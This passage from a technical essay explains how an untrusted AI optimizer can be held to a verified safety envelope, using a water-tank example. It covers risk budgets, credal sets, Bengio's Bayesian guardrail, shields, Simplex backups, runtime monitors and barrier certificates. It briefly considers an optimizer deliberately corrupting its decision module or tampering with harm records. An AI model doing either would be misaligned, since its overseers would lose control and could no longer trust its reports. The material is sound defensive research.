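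Engineers could also set a deadline, such as "the valve must move within 24 hours." This is a safety specification because a run that breaks it does so at a definite time. The state then has to include the hours elapsed, which makes the model larger, but the deletion algorithm works as before.

*Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games* (2011) instead measures a strategy's permissiveness by the average number or weight of the transitions it blocks. Its games can express goals that the system must reach repeatedly, as well as things it must avoid. Finding the best strategy by this measure is in NP ∩ coNP, the class of problems whose "yes" and "no" answers both have proofs that a computer can check quickly, although finding those proofs may take much longer.

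### A limit on the chance of harm

So far the tank's model lists the possible demands but not their probabilities. Suppose the engineers know that each hour has a 10% chance of no demand, independently of other hours, and that the town will accept a 1% chance of the level ever leaving the range from 1 to 9.

The table excludes an inflow of 2 at level 7 after a setting of 1. If the controller chooses it anyway, closes the valve as far as it can after a dry first hour, and otherwise keeps to the table, the tank overflows only when that hour and the next are both dry. The chance of that is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. A controller that makes this move once in the tank's lifetime is therefore acceptable, but one that makes it on a hundred separate occasions has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of causing an overflow.

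No list of permitted actions based only on the level and last setting can separate these two controllers. A list that includes the risky inflow lets the optimizer choose it every time the state comes up, but excluding it also forbids the controller that would have used it just once. The permitted actions depend on the past because risk taken now reduces the risk allowed later.

The engineers can restore a list for each state by adding the remaining allowance, r, to the state. Write p(d) for the probability of demand d. An inflow is then permissible if they can give each possible demand an allowance r_d such that

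r ≥ p(0) r₀ + p(1) r₁ + p(2) r₂,

where each r_d is at least the smallest risk that any controller could achieve from the state that follows. For the risky move, a dry hour leads to (9,2), where the smallest achievable risk is 10%. Covering it costs 0.1 × 10%, which is the whole 1% allowance, so r₁ and r₂ have to be 0. If there is some demand after all, the tank is back in a safe state but the allowance is gone. Restoring it after every lucky escape would let the controller repeat the gamble indefinitely, and the overall risk would exceed the limit.

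Tracking this allowance is harder than checking a table. The allowance can be any number between 0 and 1, so a finite algorithm has to round it, always in the cautious direction. An optimizer that gains from risky moves will also tend to use all of it.

### When nobody can justify the probabilities

The 10% figure might itself be uncertain. For example, demand might differ during holidays, and the engineers might not know how often a given hour will follow the holiday pattern or the usual one. They could then use a convex set of distributions, called a credal set, as in the Open Agency Architecture. "Convex" means that the set contains every weighted average of any two distributions in it.

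Let the set contain these two distributions and all their averages:

| Pattern | No demand | Demand 1 | Demand 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5% | 60% | 35% |
| Holiday | 20% | 60% | 20% |

The verifier uses the worst distribution in the set. For the risky inflow at level 7, this is the holiday pattern, which gives an overflow risk of 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. The ordinary pattern gives only 0.25%, but the 1% limit now rules out the move because the engineers can't show that the holiday pattern won't apply. The verifier needs to check only the two original patterns at each step, because the risk under any average of them lies between their separate risks.

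The world model that Dalrymple and colleagues define returns such a set for each state and action, so the worst distribution may change from hour to hour. When the tank is nearly full, the verifier fears the holiday pattern, with its many dry hours. When the tank is nearly empty, it fears the ordinary pattern, with its many hours of heavy demand. The smallest achievable risk v in each state then satisfies

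v(s) = min over actions, max over distributions P in the set, of Σ P(s′) v(s′),

where the sum is over the possible next states s′, and v is 1 once the level has left its range. To compute v, the verifier starts from the states where harm has already happened and works backwards, as in the deletion algorithm.

Both of the tank's earlier models are special cases. If the set contains just one distribution, v is an ordinary probability. If it contains every distribution over the three demands, the result is the original nondeterministic model. The set then includes the distribution that makes a dry hour certain, so the worst-case risk of the excluded move is 100%.

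In his first thesis for Safeguarded AI, Dalrymple explains why he wants both probability and nondeterminism. Assigning probabilities is more cautious than predicting a single outcome, but it still requires a probability for everything. Some sets of possibilities have no natural probability measure, or even a standard way to treat their members as equally likely. For example, it is hard to see what "equally likely" would mean for all the ways a town might use its water in thirty years. Dalrymple calls this Knightian uncertainty, as opposed to Bayesian uncertainty, which probabilities can express.

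Nondeterminism alone would be too strict. Every valve and sensor in a waterworks can fail, so a model without probabilities would have to allow for all of them failing in the same hour, and hardly any controller could be proved safe under that assumption. With a credal set, engineers can use failure rates for the valves, where they have good data, and leave people's behaviour open within limits.

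Researchers have discovered versions of this idea several times, under names such as "imprecise probability" and "robust Bayes". In his thesis, Dalrymple cites two groups that independently developed much the same mathematical structure for combining probability with nondeterminism, one of them through work on AI safety. He wanted a single modelling language built on such a structure, so that separate models of, say, an epidemic and a power grid could work together.

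### Harm compared with doing nothing

Every specification up to this point has described what happens to the tank, regardless of who caused it. The example in Dalrymple's thesis that limits injuries to people who would otherwise have been unharmed needs a comparison between two runs of the model. Both runs have the same unknowns, such as the same demand in every hour, but in one of them the AI controller does nothing. The specification has the form

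P(harm with the controller, and no harm without it) ≤ p.

For the tank, "doing nothing" means leaving the valve where it is. The level is 7 and the valve is at 1 when the controller sets the inflow to 2. Two dry hours follow, and the level goes to 9 and then to 10. If the valve had stayed at 1, the level would have gone to 8 and then to 9, so this overflow counts against the controller.

If a third dry hour follows, the neglected tank overflows as well, so over a three-hour period the specification does not count the controller's overflow. If each hour has a 10% chance of being dry, the controller still overflows the tank 1% of the time, but the chance of an overflow that counts is 1% − 0.1% = 0.9%.

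To compute an envelope for this specification, the engineers can extend the real tank's state with the level of an imaginary tank whose valve stays at 1. The imaginary tank has nine acceptable levels and a tenth value for "has failed", so the model grows from 36 states to 360. The deletion algorithm can then search for states in which the real tank fails and the imaginary one doesn't. Once the imaginary tank has failed, the envelope permits every inflow the valve can reach, however full the real tank is.

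A more basic weakness of the comparison is that a controller that does nothing always satisfies it, even if the tank overflows when one turn of the valve would have prevented it. This may be acceptable if the system's owners only want it not to add dangers of its own, but it is a poor standard for a system that people rely on to prevent harm.

Dalrymple and colleagues outline a definition that avoids this problem by comparing outcomes with a default. A causal model assigns each outcome a utility between 0 and 1, and the context determines a default utility, based on what would normally be expected. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome whose utility is below the default and some alternative would have led to a better one. If the default for the tank is that it doesn't overflow, a controller that leaves the valve open while the tank fills does cause harm, because it could have closed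 the valve.

Whether an outcome counts as harm then depends largely on the default. Suppose an overflow has a utility of 0, a steady level of 3 has 0.6, and a steady level of 7, which leaves water for fighting fires, has 1. With a default of 0.5, only the overflow is harmful. With a default of 0.8, a controller that could have kept the level at 7 also causes harm by letting it settle at 3. Dalrymple and colleagues call their definition a starting point and admit that it would be difficult to apply in a complex world model.

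### Bengio's guardrail

A credal set doesn't rank its distributions by plausibility. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that assigns a probability to each theory in a collection of theories about the world and updates these probabilities as data come in. Before the AI acts, a guardrail estimates the probability of harm and rejects the action if the estimate is too high.

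Bengio and colleagues propose estimating risk with the most pessimistic theory among those that are still plausible. If the system instead averaged over all the theories, weighted by their probabilities, a danger predicted by the true theory might barely change the estimate when the system considers that theory unlikely. Using the most pessimistic of all the theories would be safe, but a single absurd theory could then block every action.

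The main result works as follows. Rank the theories from most to least probable, given the data. Keep each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Let P(i*) be the probability that the system gave the true theory before seeing any data. If α < δ P(i*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and for all actions,

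true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm according to any theory kept.

The proof relies on the fact that, under Bayesian updating, the true theory's probability has at most a δ chance of ever falling below δ times its starting value, even though misleading data can lower it. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory always passes the test. When it does, the largest estimate among the theories kept is at least as large as the true theory's estimate.

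The result requires a finite or countable collection of theories that includes the true one, and the true theory must have a starting probability above 0. The result can hold for data that the AI's changing behaviour produces, because it doesn't require independent observations.

Suppose the chance of a dry hour for the tank is 5%, 10% or 20% under three theories that are equally likely at first. After fifteen hours, all with some demand, the theories' probabilities are about 66%, 29% and 5%. The risky inflow at level 7 has a 0.25%, 1% or 4% chance of causing an overflow under the respective theories. The average weighted by the theories' probabilities is 0.66%, which would satisfy a limit of 1%.

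For 90% confidence, δ is 0.1 and α has to be below one thirtieth. With α = 0.03, all three theories are still plausible enough to keep, so the bound is 4% and the guardrail rejects the inflow. After twenty hours, none of them dry, the third theory's probability has fallen to 2.3%. This is below α, so the theory is dropped, the bound falls to 1%, and the inflow becomes acceptable. The guardrail can therefore permit more as observations accumulate, whereas the table for the tank stays the same until somebody revises the world model.

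The paper has a simpler bound for independent observations, which uses the theory with the highest product of probability and estimated harm. After fifteen hours that is the second theory, so the estimate is 1%. If the third theory were true, this estimate would be too low. The result guarantees only that the estimate becomes a valid bound after some unspecified finite number of observations.

### How the guardrail did in an experiment

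Bengio and colleagues tested several guardrails on a game in which an agent chooses among ten options, each with an unknown average reward. The agent tries to get high rewards, but a reward above a certain threshold causes an explosion and ends the game, which otherwise lasts up to 25 turns. The rewards depend on ten hidden yes-or-no values, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations. The researchers ran 10,000 games for each setting.

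The main guardrail rejected almost every option when α was close to 0, and the agent rarely exploded but earned little. With α close to 1, the guardrail rejected very few options, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, its results were similar to the plain weighted average's, sometimes better and sometimes worse. At high values of α, it usually underestimated the danger of options with a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

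The theorem covers only a small part of this range. Each combination starts with a probability of 1/1,024, so even a guarantee with 90% confidence requires α below about 0.0001. The theorem guarantees nothing when α is above about 0.001. The results at intermediate values are evidence about this particular game, and the formal bound doesn't support them.

A limit on the risk of each action is also not a limit on the risk of the whole run, as with the repeated risky moves at the tank. One guardrail in the experiment had access to the true theory and still allowed many explosions when the limit was 10% per turn. If every action carried that much risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 turns would be about 93%.

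The guardrail also doesn't guarantee that an acceptable action will always be left. In the experiment, the game ended if the guardrail rejected all ten options. A waterworks can't stop like that, because people keep drawing water. The definition of harm also has to look far enough ahead. If "harm" meant an overflow within the next hour, the risky inflow at level 7 would seem perfectly safe.

In return, developers don't have to write a formal safety constraint, but they do need a source of data about harm, which the paper leaves to future work. One difficulty is that the records might be wrong. As long as they are accurate, the theory "harm has occurred" makes the same predictions as the theory "the records show that harm has occurred", so the data can't favour the right one. Bengio and colleagues point out that, with a small enough α, the guardrail would very probably keep both theories.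 If the right theory counts tampering with the records as harmful, the system could then avoid even the first act of tampering.

### How the computation grows

The deletion algorithm does little work for each state. In one pass over the tank, it considers 270 combinations of state, inflow and demand, and the whole calculation takes three passes. But each added variable multiplies the number of states. Two such tanks have 36² = 1,296 joint states. Ten have about 3.7 × 10¹⁵, and the first pass over them would consider about 2 × 10²⁴ combinations.

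If the tanks are independent, the engineers can compute an envelope for each one separately, without considering joint states. But if all ten share a pump that can't supply them all at once, a safe inflow for one tank may depend on the levels of the others. The engineers could still calculate the envelopes separately by giving each tank a fixed share of the pump, but this would forbid some safe combinations of inflows.

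More complicated specifications also enlarge the model. A deadline of 24 hours adds a clock, a limit on total risk adds the remaining allowance, and a comparison with inaction adds an imaginary tank. Goals that must be reached repeatedly can enlarge it even more. Bernet and colleagues convert games with such goals into safety games that can be exponentially larger, although their algorithm avoids storing the whole safety game.

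The usual way to keep the computation manageable is to leave out whatever has no bearing on safety. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, the amount of computation depends on the specification and a coarse model of the environment, not on how detailed the rest of the system is. In the paper's hot-water tank example, the heater's energy use isn't known in advance, and the calculation ignores it. Similarly, the optimizer for the water tank could use a thousand price signals without adding any states to the envelope.

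This works less well when many variables do affect safety, as they would for an AI system acting in a whole economy. The Bayesian guardrail has the same problem with the number of theories, which would double with each hidden yes-or-no value added to the ten in its game. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to estimate the probabilities quickly, but correcting for the networks' errors without losing the guarantee is still an open problem.

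With the run-time checks that Dalrymple's thesis suggests, the verifier considers only the system's current situation. Looking ahead can still take a lot of computation. For a fixed twelve-hour plan for a single tank, there are 3¹² = 531,441 possible sequences of demand. Merging sequences that lead to the same level makes this manageable for one tank, but less so for many connected ones, and the verifier has to finish before the next action is due.

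## How is an untrusted optimizer held to the permitted set?

The tank's table of permitted inflows has no effect until something enforces it. Engineers can put a filter between the optimizer and the valve, or switch control to a simpler controller when the optimizer selects a dangerous inflow. They can also restrict the optimizer to choices that a verified program leaves open, or prove before connecting the finished optimizer that it will only select inflows in the table. Each method requires people to trust something other than the optimizer, and what they must trust differs a good deal from method to method.

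### Filtering the actions

A shield removes or replaces actions outside the envelope while the system learns or runs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* builds two kinds of shield from the same solved game. A preemptive shield gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from at each step. A post-posed shield checks the action the learner has chosen and replaces it with a safe one if it is unsafe.

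When the tank is at level 7 and the previous setting was 1, a preemptive shield would limit the network to inflows of 0 and 1. With a post-posed shield, the network could output 2, and the shield would replace it with 0 or 1, whichever the designers had fixed as the substitute. The network can also output a ranking, such as 2, 1, 0. The shield then applies the first safe entry, which is 1, and selects an inflow itself only if every entry is unsafe.

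A post-posed shield works even with a finished network that nobody can retrain, and the network doesn't need any information about the shield. If the network is still learning, its designers have to decide what reward to give an unsafe action that the shield replaced. They can penalize the action, which teaches the network to avoid it but doesn't guarantee that the final policy will. Or they can give it the reward that the substitute action earned, in which case the final policy may still choose many unsafe actions, because training never penalized them for being unsafe. Either way, the shield has to stay in place after training, since neither choice guarantees that the network is safe on its own.

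Some learning algorithms are proven to converge on the best policy if the environment is a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action. The proof can still apply when a shield is added, because the shield and the environment can together form another Markov decision process, provided that the learner can see the state of both and the shield makes any choices of its own according to probabilities that don't change over time.

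The tank shows why the first condition matters. Suppose a learner sees the level but not the last setting, and requests an inflow of 0 at level 7. It gets 0 if the last setting was 1, but 1 if the last setting was 2, because the valve can't close that far. The same request then has different effects in what looks like the same state, so the convergence proof no longer applies. A learner that sees both numbers has enough information, because the tank's shield keeps no other state. But the argument doesn't establish convergence for algorithms that had no convergence proof without the shield, which generally includes those that train deep networks.

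The researchers tested shields in simulation on four kinds of task:

- **Grid worlds.** A robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting walls, staying on a bomb for more than two steps or, on a second map, colliding with a moving opponent. Computing the shields took 2 seconds for the 9 × 9 grid and 0.6 seconds for the 15 × 9 grid. Only unshielded robots incurred penalties for breaking the rules. On the larger grid, the only learner to find the best route was a shielded one that ranked three actions and received no penalty for corrections.
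- **Driving.** A car learned to circle a block in an area of 480 × 480 pixels, moving 3 pixels and turning at most 7.5 degrees per step. The shield received a signal when a wall was less than 60 pixels away. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, and the shielded one never crashed.
- **An Atari game.** In *Seaquest*, a deep network controlled a submarine that had to surface before its oxygen ran out, but not too early. The shield prevented all violations and left the network's performance unchanged.
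- **The hot-water tank.** The shield took less than a second to compute. Learners with and without it reached the best policy, but the shielded ones got there much sooner.

The shields had unusually good information in these tests. In the grid worlds, the shield's model was exact. In *Seaquest*, the network received only the screen image, while the shield got the submarine's depth and oxygen directly from the simulator. A shield on a real submarine would rely on gauges, and if a gauge were faulty, the shield would apply the wrong list of actions.

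People who rely on a shield therefore have to trust the specification, the world model, the software that computes and runs the shield, and the sensors that supply its inputs. They also have to be sure that the optimizer has no other way to reach the valve.

### Handing over to a backup

A second approach lets the optimizer act until it might leave the permitted set, then gives control to a simpler controller. Lui Sha's "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001, as cited in Crenshaw, 2008) describes Simplex, an architecture that switches between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one.

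*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a sorting program. Engineers have verified a slow program, Bubble Sort, but cannot verify a faster one. They let the fast program rearrange the list through a verified component that prevents it from adding, deleting or altering any item. The component then checks in one pass that the result is in order. If the fast program is late or its answer is wrong, Bubble Sort sorts the list instead. The output is correct whatever the fast program does, and would be even if a person did the sorting in its place.

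Controlling a physical system is harder because there may be no way to tell whether a command is right. Sha instead checks where the command would take the system. If the simple controller could still stabilize the resulting state, the command goes ahead, whether or not it is right. In his example, the Boeing 777, the normal flight software is new and complex, while the secondary controller uses control laws from the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the region that the secondary controller can handle.

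A backup for the tank could close the valve by one step when the level is 5 or above, unless the valve is already shut, and move it one step towards 2 when the level is below 5. In all 31 states that the deletion algorithm kept, this rule picks an inflow from the table, so the backup can recover from any of them.

Now suppose the level is 5, the last setting was 2, and the optimizer asks for 3. The next level will be between 6 and 8, so a decision module that checked only the next reading would allow this. If the hour is dry, the tank reaches level 8 with the valve at 3. If the module then calls the backup, the backup closes the valve as fast as it can, to 2, but another dry hour still takes the level to 10 because the module called the backup an hour too late.

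The module should instead check whether the backup can recover from *every* state that might follow the action. The backup can't recover from level 8 with the valve at 3, so the module refuses the request while the tank is still at level 5. The backup then sets the inflow to 1, and the next level is between 4 and 6. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) explain more generally in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that physical systems have inertia, so checking only that the next state is safe may leave too little time to correct course.

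The tank's backup is as good at staying in range as any controller can be. A weaker one would recover from fewer states, so the module would have to overrule the optimizer more often. Researchers are still trying to enlarge the recoverable region. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) designs backups that guarantee timely recovery and are meant to cover as much of the safe state space as possible. To save computing power, the system switches between backups that run at different rates.

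Sha lists three properties that engineers must verify. Faults in the complex component must not be able to corrupt the simple component or the software that connects them. The simple component must run on time, and it must work correctly despite all the faults the engineers have assumed possible. The first property matters most if the optimizer is a capable AI system, because then the "fault" might be a deliberate attempt to change the decision module.

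### When nobody can verify the backup either

If a system's dynamics and limits are linear, engineers have a standard way to construct a backup and a decision module together. Mehmood and colleagues point out that no such direct method exists for nonlinear systems. Their black-box version of Simplex therefore does without a verified backup. At every step:

1. The optimizer proposes a command.
2. An unverified planner extends the command into a complete plan, for example one that ends with the car parked at the roadside.
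3. The decision module checks the plan against the world model. The plan must stay safe under every disturbance in the model, even if its last command then repeats forever.
4. If the plan passes, it replaces the stored plan. If it fails, or the check takes too long, the stored plan remains.
5. The system carries out the first command of the stored plan and keeps the rest.

If the system starts with a safe plan and the module accepts only safe plans, the system stays safe whatever the optimizer and the planner do. This follows by induction, because the stored plan is safe at the start and the module can only replace it with another safe plan or shorten it by removing the command that the system has just carried out. A module that rejected every proposal would also satisfy this theorem. A second theorem therefore shows that the optimizer keeps full control if each of its commands leaves some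 safe plan available, the planner finds such a plan, and the module accepts it.

The tank has no safe plan in this sense. If demand is 0 forever, the last command has to be 0 or the tank overflows. If demand is 2 forever, it has to be at least 2 or the tank runs dry. No fixed sequence can meet both requirements, because its commands don't depend on the tank's level. The method suits systems that have somewhere safe to stop or a safe pattern to repeat, such as aircraft flying in separate circles. For other systems, Mehmood and colleagues suggest that the plan could end in a region where a simple controller with a proof of stability takes over. For the tank, this would mean relying on the verified backup again.

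In one simulation of black-box Simplex, twelve robots on a circle had to cross to the opposite side. The module rejected the proposed plan ten times, and all the robots arrived with at least 1.724 units between them, just over the required 1.7. In another simulation, groups of F-16s flew towards the centre of a circle. The planner used neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system designed for two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them come within 175 feet of each other, whereas black-box Simplex kept them 1,602 feet apart. With fifteen, the networks alone failed again, while black-box Simplex kept the aircraft at least 1,500.5 feet apart, just over the required 1,500.

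These margins show how little the module interferes, but they also leave almost no room for error in the model. The fifteen aircraft have 240 state variables in total, and the module checked their plans by simulating the flight rather than computing every outcome that disturbances could cause. It did compute every possible outcome for seven robots with uncertain positions or movements, in about 2 milliseconds.

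The check also needs to be fast. The aircraft simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time per aircraft. If fifteen aircraft take fifteen times as long on one shared processor, checking a one-minute plan would take about 16 seconds, but the system picked a new strategy every 2 seconds. A late check is safe because the stored plan continues, but the optimizer then loses control regardless of what it chose.

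### Filling in a verified program

The third mechanism comes closest to refinement as Back and Morgan meant it. Engineers write a program that leaves some choices open, prove that it is safe however those choices are made, and let a learner make them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) calls this Justified Speculative Control.

They write the program in a language for hybrid systems, which combine separate decisions with continuous motion. A semicolon means "and then", and the symbol ∪ means "do either of these". A question mark introduces a test, and a run that fails the test goes no further. A star means "repeat any number of times". The claim to prove has the form

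init → [(ctrl; plant)*] safe.

Here *ctrl* is the controller's decision and *plant* is what the physical world does next. The square brackets mean "after every possible run". So the formula means that if the system starts in a state described by *init*, it will be in a state described by *safe* after any number of rounds, with any choices.

The tank's envelope fits into this form. Its controller has four branches:

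- ?(4 ≤ x ≤ 9 and u ≤ 1); u := 0
- ?(2 ≤ x ≤ 8 and u ≤ 2); u := 1
- ?(1 ≤ x ≤ 6 and u ≥ 1); u := 2
- ?(1 ≤ x ≤ 3 and u ≥ 2); u := 3

*ctrl* joins the branches with ∪, and *plant* is (d := 0 ∪ d := 1 ∪ d := 2); x := x + u − d. *init* requires at least one branch to be open at the start, and *safe* is 1 ≤ x ≤ 9. Both the inflow and the demand use ∪ because the square brackets require safety for every choice of either. A learner that makes the choices in *ctrl* only removes possible runs, so it refines the program.

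A proof of such a formula relies on a loop invariant, a statement that is true at the start, stays true after each round and implies safety. For the tank, the invariant is that the level and setting form one of the 31 surviving states.

The bracket formula, like plain inclusion, holds trivially for a program whose tests always fail, because such a program has no runs. Fulton and Platzer rule out this case in their basic algorithm by assuming that the controller always has at least one permitted action.

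Their own example is a car that follows another at a distance. Let r be the gap between the cars and v the rate at which it is changing, which is negative when the gap is shrinking. The follower makes a new decision at least every T seconds, and its controller has three branches:

1. It may always accelerate away from the leader at a rate A, in effect by braking.
2. It may accelerate towards the leader at a rate B if r + vT − BT²/2 ≥ (v − BT)²/2A.
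3. It may keep v as it is if v = 0.

In the second branch's test, the left side is the gap after T seconds of closing in, and the right side is the further distance the car would need to stop closing in if it then braked at rate A. With A = 2, B = 1 and T = 1, a car moving at the same speed as its leader may close in if the gap is at least 0.75. Like the deletion algorithm for the tank, the test keeps the follower out of states where it is too late to brake. The controller always has a permitted action because the first branch has no test.

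Fulton and Platzer got this result without dividing the road into finitely many states, which the deletion algorithm would require. But someone had to devise the tests, and the method does not guarantee that they are as permissive as possible. For example, the third branch forbids a car that is slowly falling behind from holding its relative speed, even though the gap would only grow.

### Two monitors and a theorem

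The ModelPlex technique turns the proved formula into two checks that a computer can evaluate while the system runs, along with a proof that the checks are correct. The controller monitor tests whether *ctrl* permits a proposed action in the current state. The model monitor tests whether *plant* could have produced the new state from the previous state and the action. If the tank is at level 5 after a setting of 1, the controller monitor accepts an inflow of 2. The model monitor then accepts a next reading of 5, 6 or 7, but rejects a reading of 4, which would mean that people had drawn 3 units.

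If the last change fits the model, the learning algorithm chooses from the actions that the controller monitor permits. Otherwise, it may choose any action, because the proof no longer establishes which actions are safe.

The main theorem assumes that the formula is proved and that the model is accurate, meaning that whenever *ctrl* permits an action, the real environment responds in a way that *plant* allows. Under these assumptions, every state the system reaches while learning satisfies *safe*. The theorem assumes nothing about how the learner chooses actions, so it holds for any learning method. It also extends to the trained policy if the engineers supply a fallback policy known to be safe.

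Here, different tools establish the parts of the inclusion argument. The theorem prover shows once that everything the program permits is safe, B(E) ⊆ P. The controller monitor ensures at every step that the learner stays within the program, B(C) ⊆ B(E). Both results apply to the actual car only if the assumption about the model holds, and the model monitor can detect a failure of that assumption only after it happens.

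Fulton and Platzer tested this on the car-following task with Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each state. They trained one learner with the monitors and one without, then ran the resulting policies from all 12,848 starting states in which a safe policy existed.

| Training steps | With monitors: crashed | Fell behind | Kept pace | Without monitors: crashed | Fell behind | Kept pace |
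|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 12,559 | 289 | 10,644 | 2,162 | 42 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 12,538 | 310 | 10,462 | 2,291 | 95 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 12,375 | 473 | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

The monitored learner never crashed, as the theorem guarantees when the simulation matches the model. It also kept pace from more starting states than the unmonitored learner, which Fulton and Platzer take as a sign that the monitors make learning more efficient. Their figures show that it also fell behind more often, although their text says the opposite. After 100,000 steps, it lost the leading car from 96% of the starting states, compared with 18% for the unmonitored learner, which crashed from most of the others. The safety guarantee therefore held even though the car rarely managed to follow. Better learning methods, which Fulton and Platzer leave to future work, might do much better.

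Anyone who relies on this mechanism has to trust the model, the specification, the theorem prover and the code that runs the monitors. They also have to trust the sensors, because the method assumes the learner can observe the whole state directly.

### Certifying the optimizer itself

The remaining approach is to check the system before deployment, using a certificate. A certificate is evidence that may be hard to find but is easy to check. For a controller, it is often a function that assigns a number to each state. With a barrier function, that number stays at or above zero as long as the system is safe, and the proof shows that it can never fall below zero.

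Take the danger that the tank overflows under the simple backup rule. Let

h(x, u) = 9 − x − u(u − 1)/2.

This is the room that would remain at the top of the tank if no more water were drawn and the valve closed as fast as possible. Three conditions make h a barrier function:

1. At the start, h ≥ 0.
2. In every state where the tank has overflowed, h < 0.
3. If h ≥ 0 now, then after the controller's move and any possible demand, h ≥ 0 again.

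The engineers ensure the first by choosing where to start. The second holds because u(u − 1)/2 is never negative, so h is below 0 whenever x is above 9. For the third, suppose the level is 5 or more. If the valve is open, the rule closes it by one step, and a little algebra shows that h rises by the demand. It rises by the same amount if the valve is already shut. Below level 5, the new setting is at most 2, so the new h is more than 9 − 5 − 3 = 1. A second function of the same kind deals with running dry.

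The proof doesn't list any states and would work equally well if the level could be any number, but it covers only one controller. If the third condition required only that *some* inflow keep h at or above zero, h would be a control barrier function, and a shield could use it to define a permitted set. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in *LLM2Cert* between verifying that a suitable control exists in each state and verifying the control that a particular policy chooses.

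When outcomes depend partly on chance, a supermartingale can serve a similar purpose. It is a nonnegative function that is at least 1 wherever harm has occurred and doesn't rise on average from one step to the next. The probability that harm ever occurs is then at most the function's starting value. If that value is 0.01, the risk over the system's whole life is at most 1%.

### How far verification reaches into neural networks

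The third condition is hard to check if the controller is a neural network. For the tank, a network that reads only the level and the setting can be checked with 31 test runs, one per state. But if it also reads the electricity price, which can take any value in a range, test runs can't cover every case.

Tools such as α,β-CROWN check whether a quantity stays positive across a whole box of inputs, such as every price between two limits. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how. The tool replaces each curved operation in the calculation with straight lines above and below it, which gives a lower bound on the quantity. If the bound is positive, the condition holds for the entire box. If not, the tool splits the box and tries again, and the bounds tighten as the pieces shrink. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands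 of pieces at once.

Much of the older work relies on SMT solvers, general-purpose programs that search for values that would violate a condition. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) notes that these scale poorly to deep networks because the computation can grow exponentially. A network trained to satisfy the conditions must still be checked. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) explains that such training may produce networks that are too conservative or have no formal guarantee. A verifier can be added to the training loop, so that each counterexample it finds becomes training data for the next attempt.

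The systems involved are still small. Li and colleagues introduce their tool with a network that has two hidden layers of 16 units, or 321 adjustable numbers, and a stability check on a system with two state variables. The tool can handle more than these teaching examples, but results on a broader set of problems are also modest. Cao and colleagues assembled a benchmark of 105 verification problems from control theory, of which only 25 have five or more state variables. Fossil 2.0, which trains neural certificates and checks them with an SMT solver, could attempt 49 of the problems and verified 8. Three of those 8 failed when Cao and colleagues applied the exact conditions, without the small tolerances that such tools often allow. The method from *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025), which calculates bounds instead of using an SMT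 solver, verified 4 of the 8 problems it could attempt, and all 4 results held under the exact conditions.

AI proof search has done better on the same benchmark, but without neural controllers. In Cao and colleagues' system, a language model proposes a certificate and, where the problem needs one, a controller, both written as ordinary formulas. The system determines which conditions must hold and sends each to an SMT solver or to Lean, a proof assistant in which a small trusted program checks every proof. It returns failures to the language model, which gets up to five attempts. The system verified 81 of the 105 problems, compared with 63 for a single attempt without feedback.

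In one of its successes, a system with two state variables starts within 0.6 of the origin and must avoid a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). The language model proposed a controller and the barrier function 1 − x₁² − x₂², which is zero on the circle of radius 1 around the origin. Solvers quickly confirmed that the controller respects its limits, that the starting region lies inside the circle and that the forbidden disc lies outside it. The last condition is that motion on the circle always points inwards. This condition contains a cosine, and the only suitable solver timed out. An AI agent then proved it in Lean on the third attempt.

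Lean helped mainly with problems that involved more than polynomials. Of the 81 verified certificates, solvers alone could confirm all 41 that involved only polynomials but just 18 of the other 40. The agent repaired 21 of 26 failed proofs when it learned what had gone wrong and where, but just 1 when it learned only that the proof had failed.

This arrangement doesn't require trust in the language model, because the agent may write only the proof, not the statement it proves, and an automatic audit rejects proofs that leave gaps or add new assumptions. But solvers settled 253 of the 296 conditions, so most of the guarantee depends on software much larger than Lean's trusted core.

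AI has made it easier to certify controllers that are short enough to write down, but certifying a large trained network is about as hard as before. Cao and colleagues suggest combining their system with neural certificates, since the older tools solved two problems that theirs did not. In the meantime, engineers can ask AI for a controller that they can verify, as Tegmark and Omohundro proposed, or keep the network and enforce the envelope from outside.

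### Comparing the mechanisms

All of these mechanisms depend on the world model, the specification and the sensors. They differ in what else people must trust and in what happens when a check fails.

| Mechanism | When checking happens | What else people must trust | What happens if a check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield | Engineers compute the envelope beforehand; the shield checks each action | The software that computes and runs the shield | The learner never sees the unsafe action, or the shield replaces it |
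| Simplex | Engineers verify the backup beforehand; the decision module checks each action | The backup and the decision module | The backup takes over |
| Black-box Simplex | The decision module checks a whole plan at each step | The decision module and the first stored plan | The last safe plan continues |
| Verified program with open choices | Engineers prove the program safe beforehand; monitors check each action and its result | The theorem prover and the monitors | The learner must pick another action; if the model is wrong, it may try any action |
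| Certificate for the controller | Before deployment | The solver or proof checker, and that the deployed controller is the one they checked | Engineers don't deploy the controller, or they revise it and try again |

Only the mechanism in the last row needs a new proof when the optimizer changes. If the tank's network were retrained, its certificate would become invalid at the first update, and the engineers would need another before they could reconnect the valve. But a certified controller runs without a monitor that must finish its check before the next action is due, and without a sudden change of controller mid-run.

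## What does the arrangement secure?

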